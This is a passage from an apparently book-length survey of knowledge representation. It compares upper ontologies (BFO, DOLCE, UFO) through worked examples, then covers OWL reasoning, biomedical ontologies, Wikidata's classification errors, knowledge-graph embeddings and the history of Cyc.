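A clay statue raises a different problem, whether the statue and its clay are one thing or two. Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues (2023), in *DOLCE*, count them as two things in the same place. If they were one thing, whatever is true of the clay would be true of the statue, but the clay existed earlier, would survive if someone squashed the statue, and didn't need a sculptor to exist. The alternative is to accept only the clay and say that it is a statue for a while, as a person is a child for a while. If objects have four dimensions, the puzzle mostly disappears, because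 the statue is one stretch of the clay's history.

Designers must also decide whether qualities are things. Reification turns red into one thing that all red objects have in common, but in DOLCE a red rose also has its own individual colour. If a book cover is exactly the same shade, the rose and the cover have separate colours with the same value, which is a position in a space of possible colours. When the rose turns brown in autumn, its individual colour persists but the value changes. Treating qualities as things helps with linking data. In *gUFO*, a version of UFO for data on the web, Almeida, Guizzardi and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Moon's mass, which one database may record in kilograms and another in short tons. If the mass is a thing with two values attached, a program can tell that both figures describe the same mass.

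Designers of upper ontologies also choose whether to include abstract things. BFO has no category for sets or numbers, and its designers treat times as occurrents and places as continuants. They also hold that general terms such as "cat" stand for universals, which exist in the world whether or not anyone thinks about them. Others hold that such terms stand for concepts in people's minds, and the two sides have argued at length.

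### A table loses a leg

These choices are easier to judge in an example. For a 2022 special issue of the journal *Applied Ontology*, the teams behind seven upper ontologies modelled the same everyday cases. In one, someone replaces a leg of a four-legged wooden table. The table is later demolished, but the wood remains. Here, leg4 is the old leg and leg5 is the new one; t1 is a time before the replacement, t2 a time after it, and t3 a time after the demolition.

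In DOLCE the model has tables and legs, and also the wood that constitutes them. Slightly simplified, it includes:

PartOf(leg4, table1, t1) ∧ ¬PartOf(leg4, table1, t2) ∧ PartOf(leg5, table1, t2)

Constitutes(wood4, leg4, t1) ∧ Constitutes(wood5, leg5, t2)

Present(table1, t2) ∧ ¬Present(table1, t3) ∧ Present(wood5, t3)

If wood constitutes each part of the table, then all that wood together constitutes the table. So the table at t2 is the same table as before, made of partly different wood. This depends on what counts as the same table. Borgo and colleagues assume for simplicity that a table lasts as long as its top does, so it is still the same table after a leg is replaced, but replacing the top would make it a new one.

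BFO has no relation of constitution. Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg (2021), in *Basic Formal Ontology*, work with a single portion of wood that exists throughout:

PartOf(leg4, wood1, t1) ∧ ¬PartOf(leg4, wood1, t2) ∧ PartOf(leg5, wood1, t2)

Bears(wood1, tableFunction1)

¬Exists(tableFunction1, t3) ∧ Exists(wood1, t3)

A function in BFO is a disposition that something has because of how evolution or a designer made it. The wood is a table as long as it has a table's function, and it loses that function in the demolition. Nothing else ceases to exist, though Otte and colleagues leave open whether the legs lose their functions too.

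UFO describes a table in three layers. Portions of wood constitute components, such as legs and a top, and the components make up the table by playing roles in it, such as right front leg. The table needs a leg in each of the four roles, but not any particular leg. Guizzardi and colleagues drew this as a diagram and had software generate sample situations that their axioms allow. In one of these, a right rear leg serves instead as the left front leg of the same table, which is a reasonable result.

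| | BFO | DOLCE | UFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the table is | wood with a table's function | an object that wood constitutes | an object whose components play roles |
| After the new leg | the same wood with a new part | the same table, partly different wood | the same table, a new component in the role |
| After the demolition | the wood remains without the function | the table is gone, the wood remains | the table is gone, the wood remains |

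All three models fit the story. But suppose one firm lists the contents of a house in the style of DOLCE and another uses BFO. The first list may contain both a table and some wood where the second has only wood. A program that merges the lists must account for this difference, or it may count the table twice. The two firms also disagree about whether the wood after the repair is the same wood the carpenter first delivered.

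The formal language can also cause problems. In BFO's main version for the web, the parthood relation holds between two continuants if one is part of the other at some time. It can record that both legs were once parts of the table, but not that one came after the other. Almeida and colleagues, whose system competes with BFO, instead record a situation with a beginning and an end for each temporary part.

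### A post that nobody holds

In another case, Mr Potter, who teaches class 2C at a school, resigns at the start of the spring break, and Mrs Bumblebee takes over when it ends. During the break nobody is the teacher of 2C, but the school presumably still has a post to fill.

In DOLCE the post is easy to represent. A role is a concept, which belongs to the category of social objects, and it can exist while it classifies nobody. With t2 now as the break:

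∀x ¬Classifies(teacherOf2C, x, t2)

Borgo and colleagues add an axiom that at most one person can fill this role at a time, so Mrs Bumblebee replaces Mr Potter. The role of student has no such limit, so when Mary leaves the class and John joins it, John does not replace her.

In BFO a role depends on the person who has it. Mr Potter's role ends when he resigns, and Mrs Bumblebee later gets a new one. While the job is vacant, there is nothing for an advertisement to refer to. Otte and colleagues acknowledge that BFO has no well-developed treatment of posts and offices. They suggest classifying them with things like the text of a novel, which can exist in many copies and doesn't depend on any single one.

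Guizzardi and colleagues represent Mr Potter's employment, and his assignment to a course, as things in their own right. A different teacher can be assigned to the same course later, so the course connects the two teachers, but Guizzardi and colleagues don't work out what happens during the vacancy. A post would be simple to add to either system, but two groups who add it separately may well do it differently, which a shared top level is supposed to prevent.

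### Why "student" cannot stand above "person"

Around 2000 Nicola Guarino, one of DOLCE's designers, and Christopher Welty devised a method called OntoClean for finding mistakes in a hierarchy of classes. Its best-known test uses the notion of rigidity. A class is rigid if its members could not exist without belonging to it. It is anti-rigid if each of its members could exist without belonging to it. With □ for "in every possible world" and ◇ for "in at least one", and leaving aside worlds where x doesn't exist:

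Rigid(k) ↔ ∀x (◇InstanceOf(x, k) → □InstanceOf(x, k))

AntiRigid(k) ↔ ∀x (◇InstanceOf(x, k) → ◇¬InstanceOf(x, k))

Person is rigid, because Ann can't stop being a person and still exist. Student is anti-rigid, because she can leave university. If Person were a subclass of Student, Ann would be a student in every world, since she is a person in every world. But Student is anti-rigid, so there is a world in which she isn't a student, which is a contradiction. A rigid class therefore can't be a subclass of an anti-rigid one. The reverse is allowed, so Student can be a subclass of Person.

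Hardly anyone would deliberately make Person a subclass of Student, but the same mistake is easier to make with Customer. A shop sells to people and to companies, so it may seem natural to make Person and Organization subclasses of Customer. This implies that anyone who has never bought anything is not a person. To fix this, one can define a class of personal customers under both Person and Customer, and a class of corporate customers under both Organization and Customer.

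Almeida and colleagues provide rules that a program can use to find such mistakes. Another of their rules prevents anything from belonging to two basic kinds at once, such as person and organization. But someone first has to label each class as rigid or not, and people have since tried using language models for this too. The rules check only whether the labels fit the hierarchy, so two teams can label Table differently and both pass. In the BFO model, Table is not rigid, because the wood stops being a table and goes on existing. In DOLCE, a modeler can treat being a table either as essential to an object or as a role it plays for a time.

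### Several standards instead of one

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) avoided the IEEE group's difficulty by approving more than one upper ontology. The first part of its standard ISO/IEC 21838, published in 2021, sets requirements for each one, including human-readable, non-circular definitions and formal versions in OWL and in Common Logic, a standard notation for logic. The designers must also show how their ontology would handle many subjects, including time, parts, causes, information, money and mental states.

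BFO became the second part of ISO/IEC 21838, also in 2021. DOLCE followed in 2023, along with TUpper, which its designers assembled from ontologies in existing international standards. By March 2026 UFO had become a draft standard. People who follow ISO/IEC 21838 therefore have to be clear about what their categories mean, but they can still give different accounts of the wood.

BFO has the widest documented use. It has only 36 classes, according to Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg (2022), and more than 350 projects use it. The best known are in the OBO Foundry, a collection of biomedical ontologies that includes the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do. BFO contains no terms from biology or any other single subject. Even the terms for sentences and data items are in a separate ontology, the Information Artifact Ontology.

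BFO lacks many of the terms that a working database of everyday institutional data needs. The Common Core Ontologies, a set of eleven mid-level ontologies, supply some of these, including terms for people, organisations, facilities, artefacts and units of measurement. In early 2024 the US Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies adopted BFO and the Common Core Ontologies as their baseline standards for formal ontologies. Twenty years earlier, Semy and colleagues were still asking whether any standard upper ontology made sense for the US government.

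People have drawn on DOLCE in work on museum records and legal databases. Almeida and colleagues list uses of UFO's web version in Dutch health care and in investigations of crimes against children.

### Does a shared top level help?

Wide use shows that many organisations expect a benefit from upper ontologies, but it does not show that they got one. Borgo, Galton and Kutz, who work in the field, write that engineers who started from the same upper ontology and worked on the same topic could still produce models that contradicted each other. They call this "puzzling if not discouraging", since agreement between systems is a main purpose of ontologies. They blame philosophical documentation that few engineers could follow and a lack of step-by-step examples.

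The special issue was their remedy, and it probably helps, but it also shows that the problem has another source. The editors list five ways to read the story of the table, including as a change in relations between objects and matter, as objects taking on and losing roles, and as a process with certain regularities. Most of the seven ontologies allow more than one of these readings. A worked example can guide people towards one, but the axioms don't require it.

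Researchers have also found contradictions within a single ontology. In 2006 Ian Horrocks and Andrei Voronkov ran the theorem prover Vampire on SUMO and found that its axioms were inconsistent, so they entailed even that tables are made of water. Javier Álvez, Paqui Lucio and German Rigau later translated about 88 per cent of SUMO's axioms into a form that theorem provers handle well, and used the provers to find and repair further faults. I think this counts in favour of formal ontologies as much as against them, because a glossary in English may contain just as many contradictions, but no program could have found them so reliably.

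DOLCE has done better in this respect. Oliver Kutz and Till Mossakowski proved in 2011 that its axioms are consistent. This means only that the axioms could all be true together, not that they describe things such as tables well.

Precision is also hard to keep, because most users need a version in a language weak enough for quick and complete inference. When UFO's designers tried to fit its theory of events into OWL, they found 12,288 selections of axioms that kept as much as the language allowed. Each selection lost some of the original axioms, and Almeida and colleagues saw no clear reason to prefer one. They kept a simple core and put some of the missing axioms into separate checks. The OWL version therefore defines shared terms less precisely than the full theory does.

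Few people have run controlled comparisons. In 2011 Maria Keet taught a class of novices about DOLCE and BFO, then had them build ontologies. About a third chose to start from one of the two. On average they added more classes and axioms than those who started from nothing, and needed fewer new relations. But because the students chose for themselves, the more motivated or able ones may have picked the upper ontology. Michaël Verdonck and colleagues (2019) compared 100 students trained in either a modelling language based on UFO or a traditional one. The UFO group produced better models of the harder parts of a problem, with no significant difference in effort.

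Welty and colleagues tested the effect on a program instead of on people, and reported in 2004 that a search system gave better results after they had cleaned up its ontology with OntoClean. These studies suggest that careful general categories help individuals to build better models. None of them tested the main claim, that organisations that share a top level can combine their data more cheaply than organisations that don't. Semy and colleagues claimed only that this becomes easier "in theory".

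### Joining the systems together

Researchers have also tried to connect upper ontologies with one another. By 2006 there had been at least three attempts to merge some of them into what Mascardi and colleagues call an "upper-upper level ontology". One had ended and the other two were unfinished. In 2013 Zubeida Khan and Keet tried to match DOLCE, BFO and GFO, and found that some categories that looked equivalent led to contradictions when the ontologies were joined.

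The table of top categories shows how this can happen. Suppose we equate BFO's continuants with DOLCE's endurants, and BFO's qualities with DOLCE's qualities. In BFO the colour of a rose is a quality and therefore a continuant, so it would have to be both a quality and an endurant in DOLCE, which DOLCE doesn't allow. Each match looks right by itself, but we have to give one up or replace it with a more complicated one, such as equating endurants only with continuants that are not qualities.

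Some developers of domain ontologies have worked around this. Almeida and colleagues report that a recent sustainability ontology comes in two editions, one aligned with the web version of UFO and the other with BFO. Its users can work with either community, but its developers have to maintain both editions, and the arrangement doesn't reconcile the two upper ontologies.

### Universals or concepts

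The argument about what general terms stand for peaked in 2010 with an exchange in *Applied Ontology*. Barry Smith and Werner Ceusters defended the principle behind BFO, that an ontology should represent universals in reality rather than concepts in people's heads. Gary Merrill replied that this was bad philosophy and unnecessary for engineering. He accepted that scientists assume the world exists independently of their minds, but argued that one can believe in cats without believing in a universal, cat, that they all share. In his view, any sensible advice from the realists would remain sensible without universals.

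Smith and Ceusters argued mainly that groups coordinate better when their ontologies describe reality rather than concepts. Two groups that each describe their own concepts can both succeed while differing, so they are under no pressure to agree. If both are describing the same reality and they disagree, at least one has made a mistake, and they can look to science to find out which. Smith also thought that talk of concepts leads people to confuse things with the words for them, as in the joke that swimming is healthy and has eight letters.

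BFO's own rules suggest that universals contribute little to this. Otte and colleagues say that "medical doctor" and "dog or cat" don't correspond to universals, and treat them as defined classes. An inference engine handles a defined class much like any other, so whether a term corresponds to a universal makes little difference to what the engine derives. Otte and colleagues also accept that science can be wrong, and that people should revise an ontology when the science changes. Someone who believes in concepts could do the same. Smith and Ceusters have a good point about discipline, but it seems to depend on checking against evidence, which Merrill never asked anyone to give up.

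The principle also has drawbacks. Almeida and colleagues trace BFO's lack of sets and numbers to it, and think it may cause trouble in social subjects. UFO's designers take a position in between. They quote Brian Cantwell Smith, the philosopher who had criticised Cyc, for the view that tables and love affairs are "the world taken a certain way". On this account, the world can usefully be taken in many ways, but not all of them are acceptable, because some properties really do go together and others don't.

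### Is there a neutral top level?

A more general objection is that no set of top categories can serve everybody. Semy and colleagues quote Robert Colomb, who doubted that universal ontologies could link information systems because these systems mostly record institutional facts. Such facts, like who is married or who owns a house, hold because some institution treats them as holding, and they vary enormously from place to place. For example, a university may count someone on a year's leave as a student while the tax office does not.

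Supporters reply that the ontology can include the context. It would have one class for students under the university's rules and another for students under the tax office's, and both would be roles that people play. This works, and it lets a program look for the same person in both files. But the part the two offices share is then quite small. Everything they disagree on is in the more specific classes, where the upper ontology gives little help.

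Marriage, another case in the special issue, shows the same limit. Marriage law changes over time, but people keep using the word "marriage". An engineer can model this as the word acquiring a new meaning, or as the meaning persisting while some of the rules change. Borgo, Galton and Kutz note that the ontologies generally allow several such views, so an engineer who has chosen an upper ontology still has to choose a view.

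The table suggests a stronger version of the objection, since top levels represent even a plain physical object differently. BFO and DOLCE have no category that leaves open whether the table and its wood are one thing or two. The best reply is that a shared standard doesn't need to be neutral. Driving on the right is no more natural than driving on the left, but there are fewer collisions when everyone in a country drives on the same side. This is a good argument for the Department of Defense or the OBO Foundry, which can ask all contributors to use the same top level. It is weaker for the world as a whole, because each of the main systems already has users who would have to rebuild their work to switch.

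## Ontologies on the web and in knowledge graphs, 1998 to 2026

In 1998 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, proposed a "semantic web" whose pages would carry facts that programs could read and combine. Contributors would share only a way of naming things and a way of writing statements about them, without first having to agree on top-level categories. In 1999 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards, published a format for such statements called the Resource Description Framework (RDF).

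An RDF statement is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "Bob is interested in the Mona Lisa". A set of triples forms a graph much like Quillian's semantic networks, except that the names are global. Each thing has an identifier that looks like a web address, so the horse and the car called "mustang" can have different identifiers. In an example from W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), Bob's page identifies the painting by its address in one public database, and that database links the painting to Leonardo da Vinci's address in another.

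### Six lines and a contradiction

Two further W3C languages add meaning to the predicates. RDF Schema has classes, subclasses and statements about what a relation can join. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), from 2004, adds much more logic. These six lines use both:

1. teaches domain Teacher
2. Teacher subClassOf Person
3. Person disjointWith Organization
4. MrPotter teaches class2C
5. HillSchool type Organization
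6. HillSchool teaches class2C

Line 1 means that whatever teaches something is a teacher. A reasoner (the usual name for an inference engine in this field) derives from lines 1 and 4 that Mr Potter is a teacher, and from line 2 that he is a person, which nobody entered. The same steps imply that the school is a teacher and a person. But line 5 makes the school an organization, and by line 3 nothing can be both a person and an organization, so the six lines cannot all be true.

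Line 1 lets the reasoner conclude that the school is a person. It does not block line 6, although people who know ordinary databases often expect it to. Without line 3, which RDF Schema cannot express, the reasoner would accept that conclusion. The reasoner also cannot identify which line is wrong. The best repair may be to drop line 1, since people do say that schools teach.

### What nobody has stated

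The six lines don't mention Mrs Bumblebee, so if asked whether she teaches class 2C, a school database would answer no. An OWL reasoner would give no answer either way. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a long introduction to the subject, explains the difference with a map of Chilean flights that shows none between Arica and Viña del Mar. The closed-world assumption is that no such flight exists, while the open-world assumption, which OWL makes, allows that there may be one the map leaves out. The open-world assumption suits the web because another site may hold the missing fact.

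OWL also allows one thing to have several names. Suppose we add that a class has at most one teacher, and that Mrs Bumblebee teaches 2C. The reasoner infers that Mr Potter and Mrs Bumblebee are the same person rather than reporting an error, unless someone has stated that they are different. If we add instead that every class has a teacher, and list none for 2D, it infers that 2D has an unnamed teacher. People who want to find gaps in their data need a separate checking language, such as W3C's SHACL. OWL has no defaults either, so one penguin that cannot fly contradicts the axiom that birds fly.

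### Four sizes of OWL

If users can combine OWL's features freely, no program can determine in every case whether one graph entails another. W3C therefore defined a restricted version, OWL 2 DL, and in 2009 three smaller profiles that omit more of the language to make reasoning faster. Brachman and Levesque had described this tradeoff between expressiveness and speed.

| Language | Worst case for checking consistency | Main things it leaves out |
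|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 DL | N2EXPTIME-complete | combinations that would make reasoning undecidable, such as counting along a chain of relations |
| OWL 2 EL | PTIME-complete | "only", "or", counting, inverse relations, and "not" except between disjoint classes |
| OWL 2 RL | PTIME-complete | conclusions that something unnamed exists, or that one of two things is true |
| OWL 2 QL | NLOGSPACE-complete | "only", "or", counting, transitive relations |

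A problem is in PTIME if a program can solve it in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Problems in NLOGSPACE are also in PTIME, and need very little working memory. No method can solve every case of an N2EXPTIME-complete problem even in exponential time, though many real ontologies are far easier than the worst case.

OWL 2 EL can express that every finger is part of some hand, but not that vegetarians eat only plants. OWL 2 RL cannot express the sentence about fingers, because its simple if-then rules never introduce a hand that isn't already named. OWL 2 QL is for large databases, and its reasoner expands the query without changing the data. In an example from *Knowledge Graphs*, a search for events becomes a search for anything that is listed as an event, a festival or a periodic market, or that has a venue.

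### Genes and diagnoses

Ontologies have succeeded most clearly in biology and medicine. The Gene Ontology describes what genes do under three headings: the activity of a gene's product, where in the cell it acts, and the larger process it contributes to. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, count 39,906 terms. Curators have used them to record 1,135,364 experimentally supported findings from more than 185,000 papers.

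Biologists use the ontology mainly to interpret long lists of genes. If 200 genes are unusually active in a tumour, a program can report which terms apply to them more often than expected by chance. The hierarchy lets the program count genes with different specific terms together under a more general one.

For years the ontology grew whenever a curator could not find a suitable term. More recently, its editors added 768 terms over three years and removed 4,173, many of them redundant or imprecise. Removing terms can also create work for curators, who had to review over 2,000 annotations by hand when the editors retired a group of terms for binding to histones, the proteins that package DNA.

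SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for patient records. Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026), in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, put it at over 378,000 concepts, in use in more than 80 countries. Its editors define many concepts by their relations to others, and a classifier works out where each belongs, as in KL-ONE. In simplified form:

ViralDisease = (AND disease (SOME cause virus))

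ViralPneumonia = (AND pneumonia (SOME cause virus))

Since pneumonia is a disease, the classifier places viral pneumonia under viral disease, and a hospital that searches for viral diseases will find patients with viral pneumonia. Definitions like these need SOME but not ALL, so they fit within OWL 2 EL, and a reasoner can classify the whole vocabulary. SNOMED CT is also useful for pooling records. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* reports that OHDSI, the largest network for research on observational health data, maps diagnoses from other coding systems to SNOMED CT.

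SNOMED International publishes a new edition of SNOMED CT every month. For the *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), editors added or changed about 400 entries for chromosome bands and retired eleven concepts for patients awaiting a procedure, because waiting is an administrative matter. By December 2025, editors had retired about 144,000 concepts for stated reasons. Of these, 38,888 were duplicates and 32,800 were ambiguous.

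The Gene Ontology and SNOMED CT both have trained editors, a single broad subject, and users who benefit from a common code even if they never run a reasoner. They are weaker evidence for a shared top level. The Gene Ontology's community works under BFO, but SNOMED CT has its own top categories and has spread just as widely.

### Breadth with very little logic

Search engines and encyclopedias needed facts about everything, and their builders got them by asking much less of contributors. In 2007, researchers at two German universities launched DBpedia to turn Wikipedia articles into triples. The same year, the company Metaweb launched Freebase, which combined existing databases with entries from volunteers. Google bought Metaweb in 2010. *Structural Quality Metrics to Evaluate Knowledge Graphs* (2022) reports that Google introduced its Knowledge Graph in 2012 to work out what search terms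 mean. Freebase ended with about 3.2 billion facts on 58.7 million topics, according to *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021). Google closed it and offered the data to Wikidata, which the organisation behind Wikipedia had started in 2012.

Anyone can edit Wikidata, which now covers over 120 million items. It has the properties "instance of" and "subclass of" and a top class called "entity", but it does not compute what follows from them. Someone who wants every concrete object has to write a query that follows the subclass links. An editor can state that two classes are disjoint, but nothing stops another editor from putting an item in both.

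One sign of a classification error in Wikidata is an item that is both an instance and a subclass of the same class, as if Fido were both a dog and a kind of dog. Researchers found 15,177 such cases in early 2016. Five years later, Dadalto, Almeida and colleagues reported 2,035,434 in *Type or Individual?*, with many concentrated in biology. Wikidata had grown greatly by then, partly through bulk imports, which can repeat one mistake thousands of times.

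In *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024) tried to repair some of Wikidata's class errors. They found 113 items that were wrongly instances of themselves, several of them people, and found that "Bennifer", the nickname of a celebrity couple, was an instance of Jennifer Lopez. Such links make Human look like a class of classes. After a few hundred edits, the number of classes at least six levels of instances deep fell from 1,413 to 722. In chemistry, however, the conflicts they had hoped to remove became slightly more common.

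Other counts depend heavily on the rule used to identify errors. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, sampled six subjects and, in most of them, counted the two relations as misused in at least 40 per cent of items. In subjects such as genetics and geography, the figure was 80 to nearly 100 per cent. But their rule forbids a class to be an instance of any other meaningful class, so it would flag even Cyc's entry for water, which is correctly a subclass of one class and an instance of another. The 40 per cent is therefore not an error rate. Editors do find the distinction hard, though. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) found nearly half a million cases in which someone had replaced one relation with the other, and reported that most of these changes were probably corrections.

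In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) counted about 10 million violations of stated disjointness and traced them to 14,480 classes, some 10,700 of which were kinds of gene. Wikidata classed "gene" as an abstract entity, a sequence of information, but also classed many kinds of gene as concrete objects, molecules. Removing the links that make "gene" abstract would clear nearly all of the gene violations. Biologists had entered a huge number of facts about genes without deciding whether a gene is a sequence or a molecule, and they didn't need to decide in order to look up a gene's chromosome. An upper ontology would have required that decision at the start, but it would also have made contributing harder, and Wikidata might have ended up with far fewer facts.

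By May 2026 Wikidata had 4.2 million classes, 93 per cent of them without instances, according to *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026). It also had about 6 million facts that broke its own rules on which types a relation may join, many of them true. For example, listing *The Mask* as a notable work of Max, a dog, broke a rule that did not allow for individual animals. Peng and colleagues used language models to check each subclass link, and cut the classes to 35,000 while keeping 93 per cent of the facts they started from. Checking links one at a time can miss errors that arise from a chain of links, and in the cleaned version one such chain still makes every book a kind of state.

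### Common sense from volunteers

These graphs record who directed a film, but seldom that people sit down to watch one. In 1999 Push Singh and others at MIT began asking the public for that sort of fact. By 2004 some 14,000 volunteers had typed in about 700,000 English sentences, and a program had turned them into a network called ConceptNet:

- net —UsedFor→ catching fish
- book —AtLocation→ library
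- exercise —Causes→ sweating

Later versions added material from dictionaries, word games and other databases, including the public part of Cyc. The 2017 release had over 21 million links. ConceptNet was far easier to build than Cyc because contributors did not need to know logic. But its nodes are ordinary words and phrases, and it has no quantifiers. Woods's complaint of 1975 therefore applies to it, since the second link could be about every book or only some. A program can use such links as hints about which things are related, but cannot safely chain them into a proof.

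### Relations as movements

Neural networks work with vectors, or lists of numbers, so triples are of little direct use to them. From about 2011, researchers tried to solve this with knowledge-graph embeddings, which give each entity and relation a vector learned from the graph. TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, represents an entity as a point and a relation as a movement from one point to another. A triple (h, r, t) is plausible if h + r lands near t, and its score is the negative of the distance between them.

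Suppose TransE represents each entity and relation with only two numbers, and training has produced Paris = (1, 3), France = (4, 4), Rome = (2, 1), Italy = (5, 2.1) and capitalOf = (3, 1). Paris + capitalOf is (4, 4), the same as France. Rome + capitalOf is (5, 2), which is 0.1 from Italy and about 2.2 from France. So if the graph lacks the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, TransE can suggest it.

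A program learns the vectors by replacing one entity in a true triple with a random one, then adjusting the vectors until the true triple scores better than the altered one. The program treats the altered triple as false because nobody has stated it, an assumption that OWL avoids. That assumption is usually right, since most random triples are false.

Some logical patterns come out well. The inverse of capitalOf is simply (−3, −1), and adding two movements gives their composition. Others fail:

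| Pattern | Equations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Ann + marriedTo = Bob; Bob + marriedTo = Ann | marriedTo is zero, so Ann = Bob |
| Transitivity | finger + partOf = hand; hand + partOf = arm; finger + partOf = arm | hand = arm, so partOf is zero and all three are the same |
| Many to one | canary + subclassOf = bird; penguin + subclassOf = bird | canary = penguin |

*Link Prediction with Attention Applied on Multiple Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (2023) derives the result for symmetry, and *LineaRE* (2020) describes the problem with many-to-one relations. Real systems use many more dimensions and need the equations to hold only roughly, so canaries and penguins merely end up close together. That may help with guessing missing facts, but it is a poor basis for an ontology, because subclass links are both transitive and many-to-one. TransE also cannot express negation or disjointness,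 so it would give line 6 of the school example a score but could never detect that the six lines conflict.

Researchers fixed these failures one by one. *RotatE* (2019) replaced the movement with a rotation, so marriage can be represented as a half-turn, which takes Ann to Bob and Bob back to Ann. It still could not express transitivity. *Rot-Pro* (2021) added a projection, which can send different points to the same place, and proved that the resulting method can express symmetry, asymmetry, inversion, composition and transitivity. However, a method that can express a pattern may not learn it from the data.

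These methods also store a separate vector for each entity, so they cannot make predictions about an entity added after training. ULTRA, a model Mikhail Galkin and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns how relations tend to connect to one another, and can make predictions on graphs it was not trained on. Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 uses text as well as links. Zhao and Takeda, for example, found distances within the graph too slow to compute for all of Wikidata, so they also turned the written descriptions of items and their classes into vectors and compared those.

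Some machine-learning models still use logic. Aleksander and colleagues report that models trained with the Gene Ontology's axioms predict gene function better than models that have only the genetic sequence. The ontology's editors exclude such machine predictions because these are not yet precise enough.

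## What Cyc delivered, and common sense learned from text, 1995 to 2026

Around the start of 1995, the Cyc group left its research consortium and became a company, Cycorp. Its staff continued to write common sense in full logic, whereas the volunteers behind ConceptNet and Wikidata would later record simple links between things. Lenat thought the hand-coding stage was nearly over and that Cyc would soon contain enough knowledge to learn mostly from text. Although his predicted dates changed, he held this belief for the rest of his life.

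| Year | Forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | By 1995 Cyc will know enough to learn mainly by reading | In 1995 it had about a million axioms, nearly all entered by hand |
| 1995 | High hopes for reading and machine learning within ten years | In 2006 Cycorp's program turned English sentences into correct CycL about half the time |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | 24.5 million in 2018 |
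| 2001 | By 2011 Cyc will have learned all that humanity knows, and will turn to experiments | No sign of this by 2025 |
| 2016 | Cyc is essentially done | In 2023 people still checked each new axiom by hand |

Yuxi Liu (2025), whose history of Cyc draws on the project's archives, estimated that it had produced about 30 million assertions, cost 200 million dollars and taken 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat (2018), in *Why “AI” is Only Half the Answer*, counted 1,000 person-years by Cyc's own people and another 1,000 by collaborators, so half of the work may have come from outside the company.

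In 2001 Lenat drew a journalist a curve of Cyc's growth that rose slowly while staff entered knowledge by hand, then steeply once the public and Cyc itself took over. By Liu's figures, the knowledge base instead grew at a steady rate, doubling about every six years. The cost of each new assertion did fall to roughly a seventh of its earlier level after 2015, but many of these assertions probably came from customers' written business rules, which are easier to formalise than everyday knowledge.

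### What the customers got

By 2005 about half of Cycorp's revenue came from US government agencies. One product was the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008 and held over 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. An analyst typed a question in English, Cyc displayed fragments of logic that might match it, and the analyst picked the right ones. Cyc then combined them into a query and gave its answer with the reasoning behind it.

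Lenat's slides show what such reasoning could look like. Cyc was asked whether the Basque group ETA had carried out the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which turned out to be the work of Islamist militants, and it listed arguments on both sides. ETA had carried out three-quarters of the terrorist attacks in Spain over thirty years, and often struck near elections. But ETA usually gave a warning before an attack that would kill many civilians, and it had given none this time. It also denied responsibility, and it had never been known to do so falsely.

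The Cleveland Clinic used a similar system to find patients for medical studies. In an example from MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a doctor asks for patients with bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation that drains fluid from around the heart. The clinic's project needed about 120,000 new assertions, half a per cent of the knowledge base. Lenat said that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were in the knowledge base before the project. His figure is the best available evidence that the general knowledge was reusable, but it comes from Cyc's builder, and there was no published comparison with an ordinary search tool.

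Cyc could also work out what mistake a person would make. A pupil who always borrows when subtracting will do 44 − 11 by taking 1 from 14 to get 13, then 1 from 3 to get 2, and write 213. Cyc predicted that answer, and Lenat reported that some pupils gave it. This is good reasoning about another mind, but it needs only a small model of arithmetic and very little of Cyc's knowledge about the world.

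### A chemistry examination

The pilot for Project Halo tested Cyc and two other systems on chemistry questions. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to spend four months formalising 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The teams came from Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and a group comprising SRI International, Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. Each system then had to answer 169 new questions modelled on the Advanced Placement tests that American pupils take for college credit, and explain its answers in English. People first translated the questions into each system's formal language.

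One question of this kind gives an acid's concentration (0.2 moles per litre) and pH (3), and asks for its dissociation constant. A pH of 3 means a hydrogen-ion concentration of 0.001. The acid's other ion has the same concentration, so the constant is 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.2, or 0.000005.

Three chemists graded the answers independently. UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, a page by members of the winning team, reports that all three ranked the SRI group's system first, and that its answers would have earned a 3 on the test's five-point scale. All three systems performed about as well as the median human candidate. Cyc lost marks for its explanations, which were seldom wrong but included pages of arithmetic that obscured the chemistry.

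The result gives little support to the idea that broad common-sense knowledge makes a new subject easy. Cycorp brought about 14,000 concepts from its existing knowledge base. Ontoprise started from scratch and wrote only 41 chemistry concepts and 345 axioms for answering questions, but reached a comparable level. Chemistry questions may not need much common sense. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* reports that the pilot cost 10,000 dollars a page. At that rate, a thousand-page textbook would have cost ten million dollars.

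### Why Cycorp switched off its theorem prover

By 2023 Cyc had grown from about twenty specialised reasoners to over 1,100. One of them computes in advance everything that follows from each transitive relation, so it can check whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up a single entry. Cyc used its general theorem prover only when none of the other reasoners could make progress.

Lenat and Marcus (2023) disclosed in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc's general prover, used as a last resort, had timed out on over a million queries in a row. Cycorp turned it off around 2010, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

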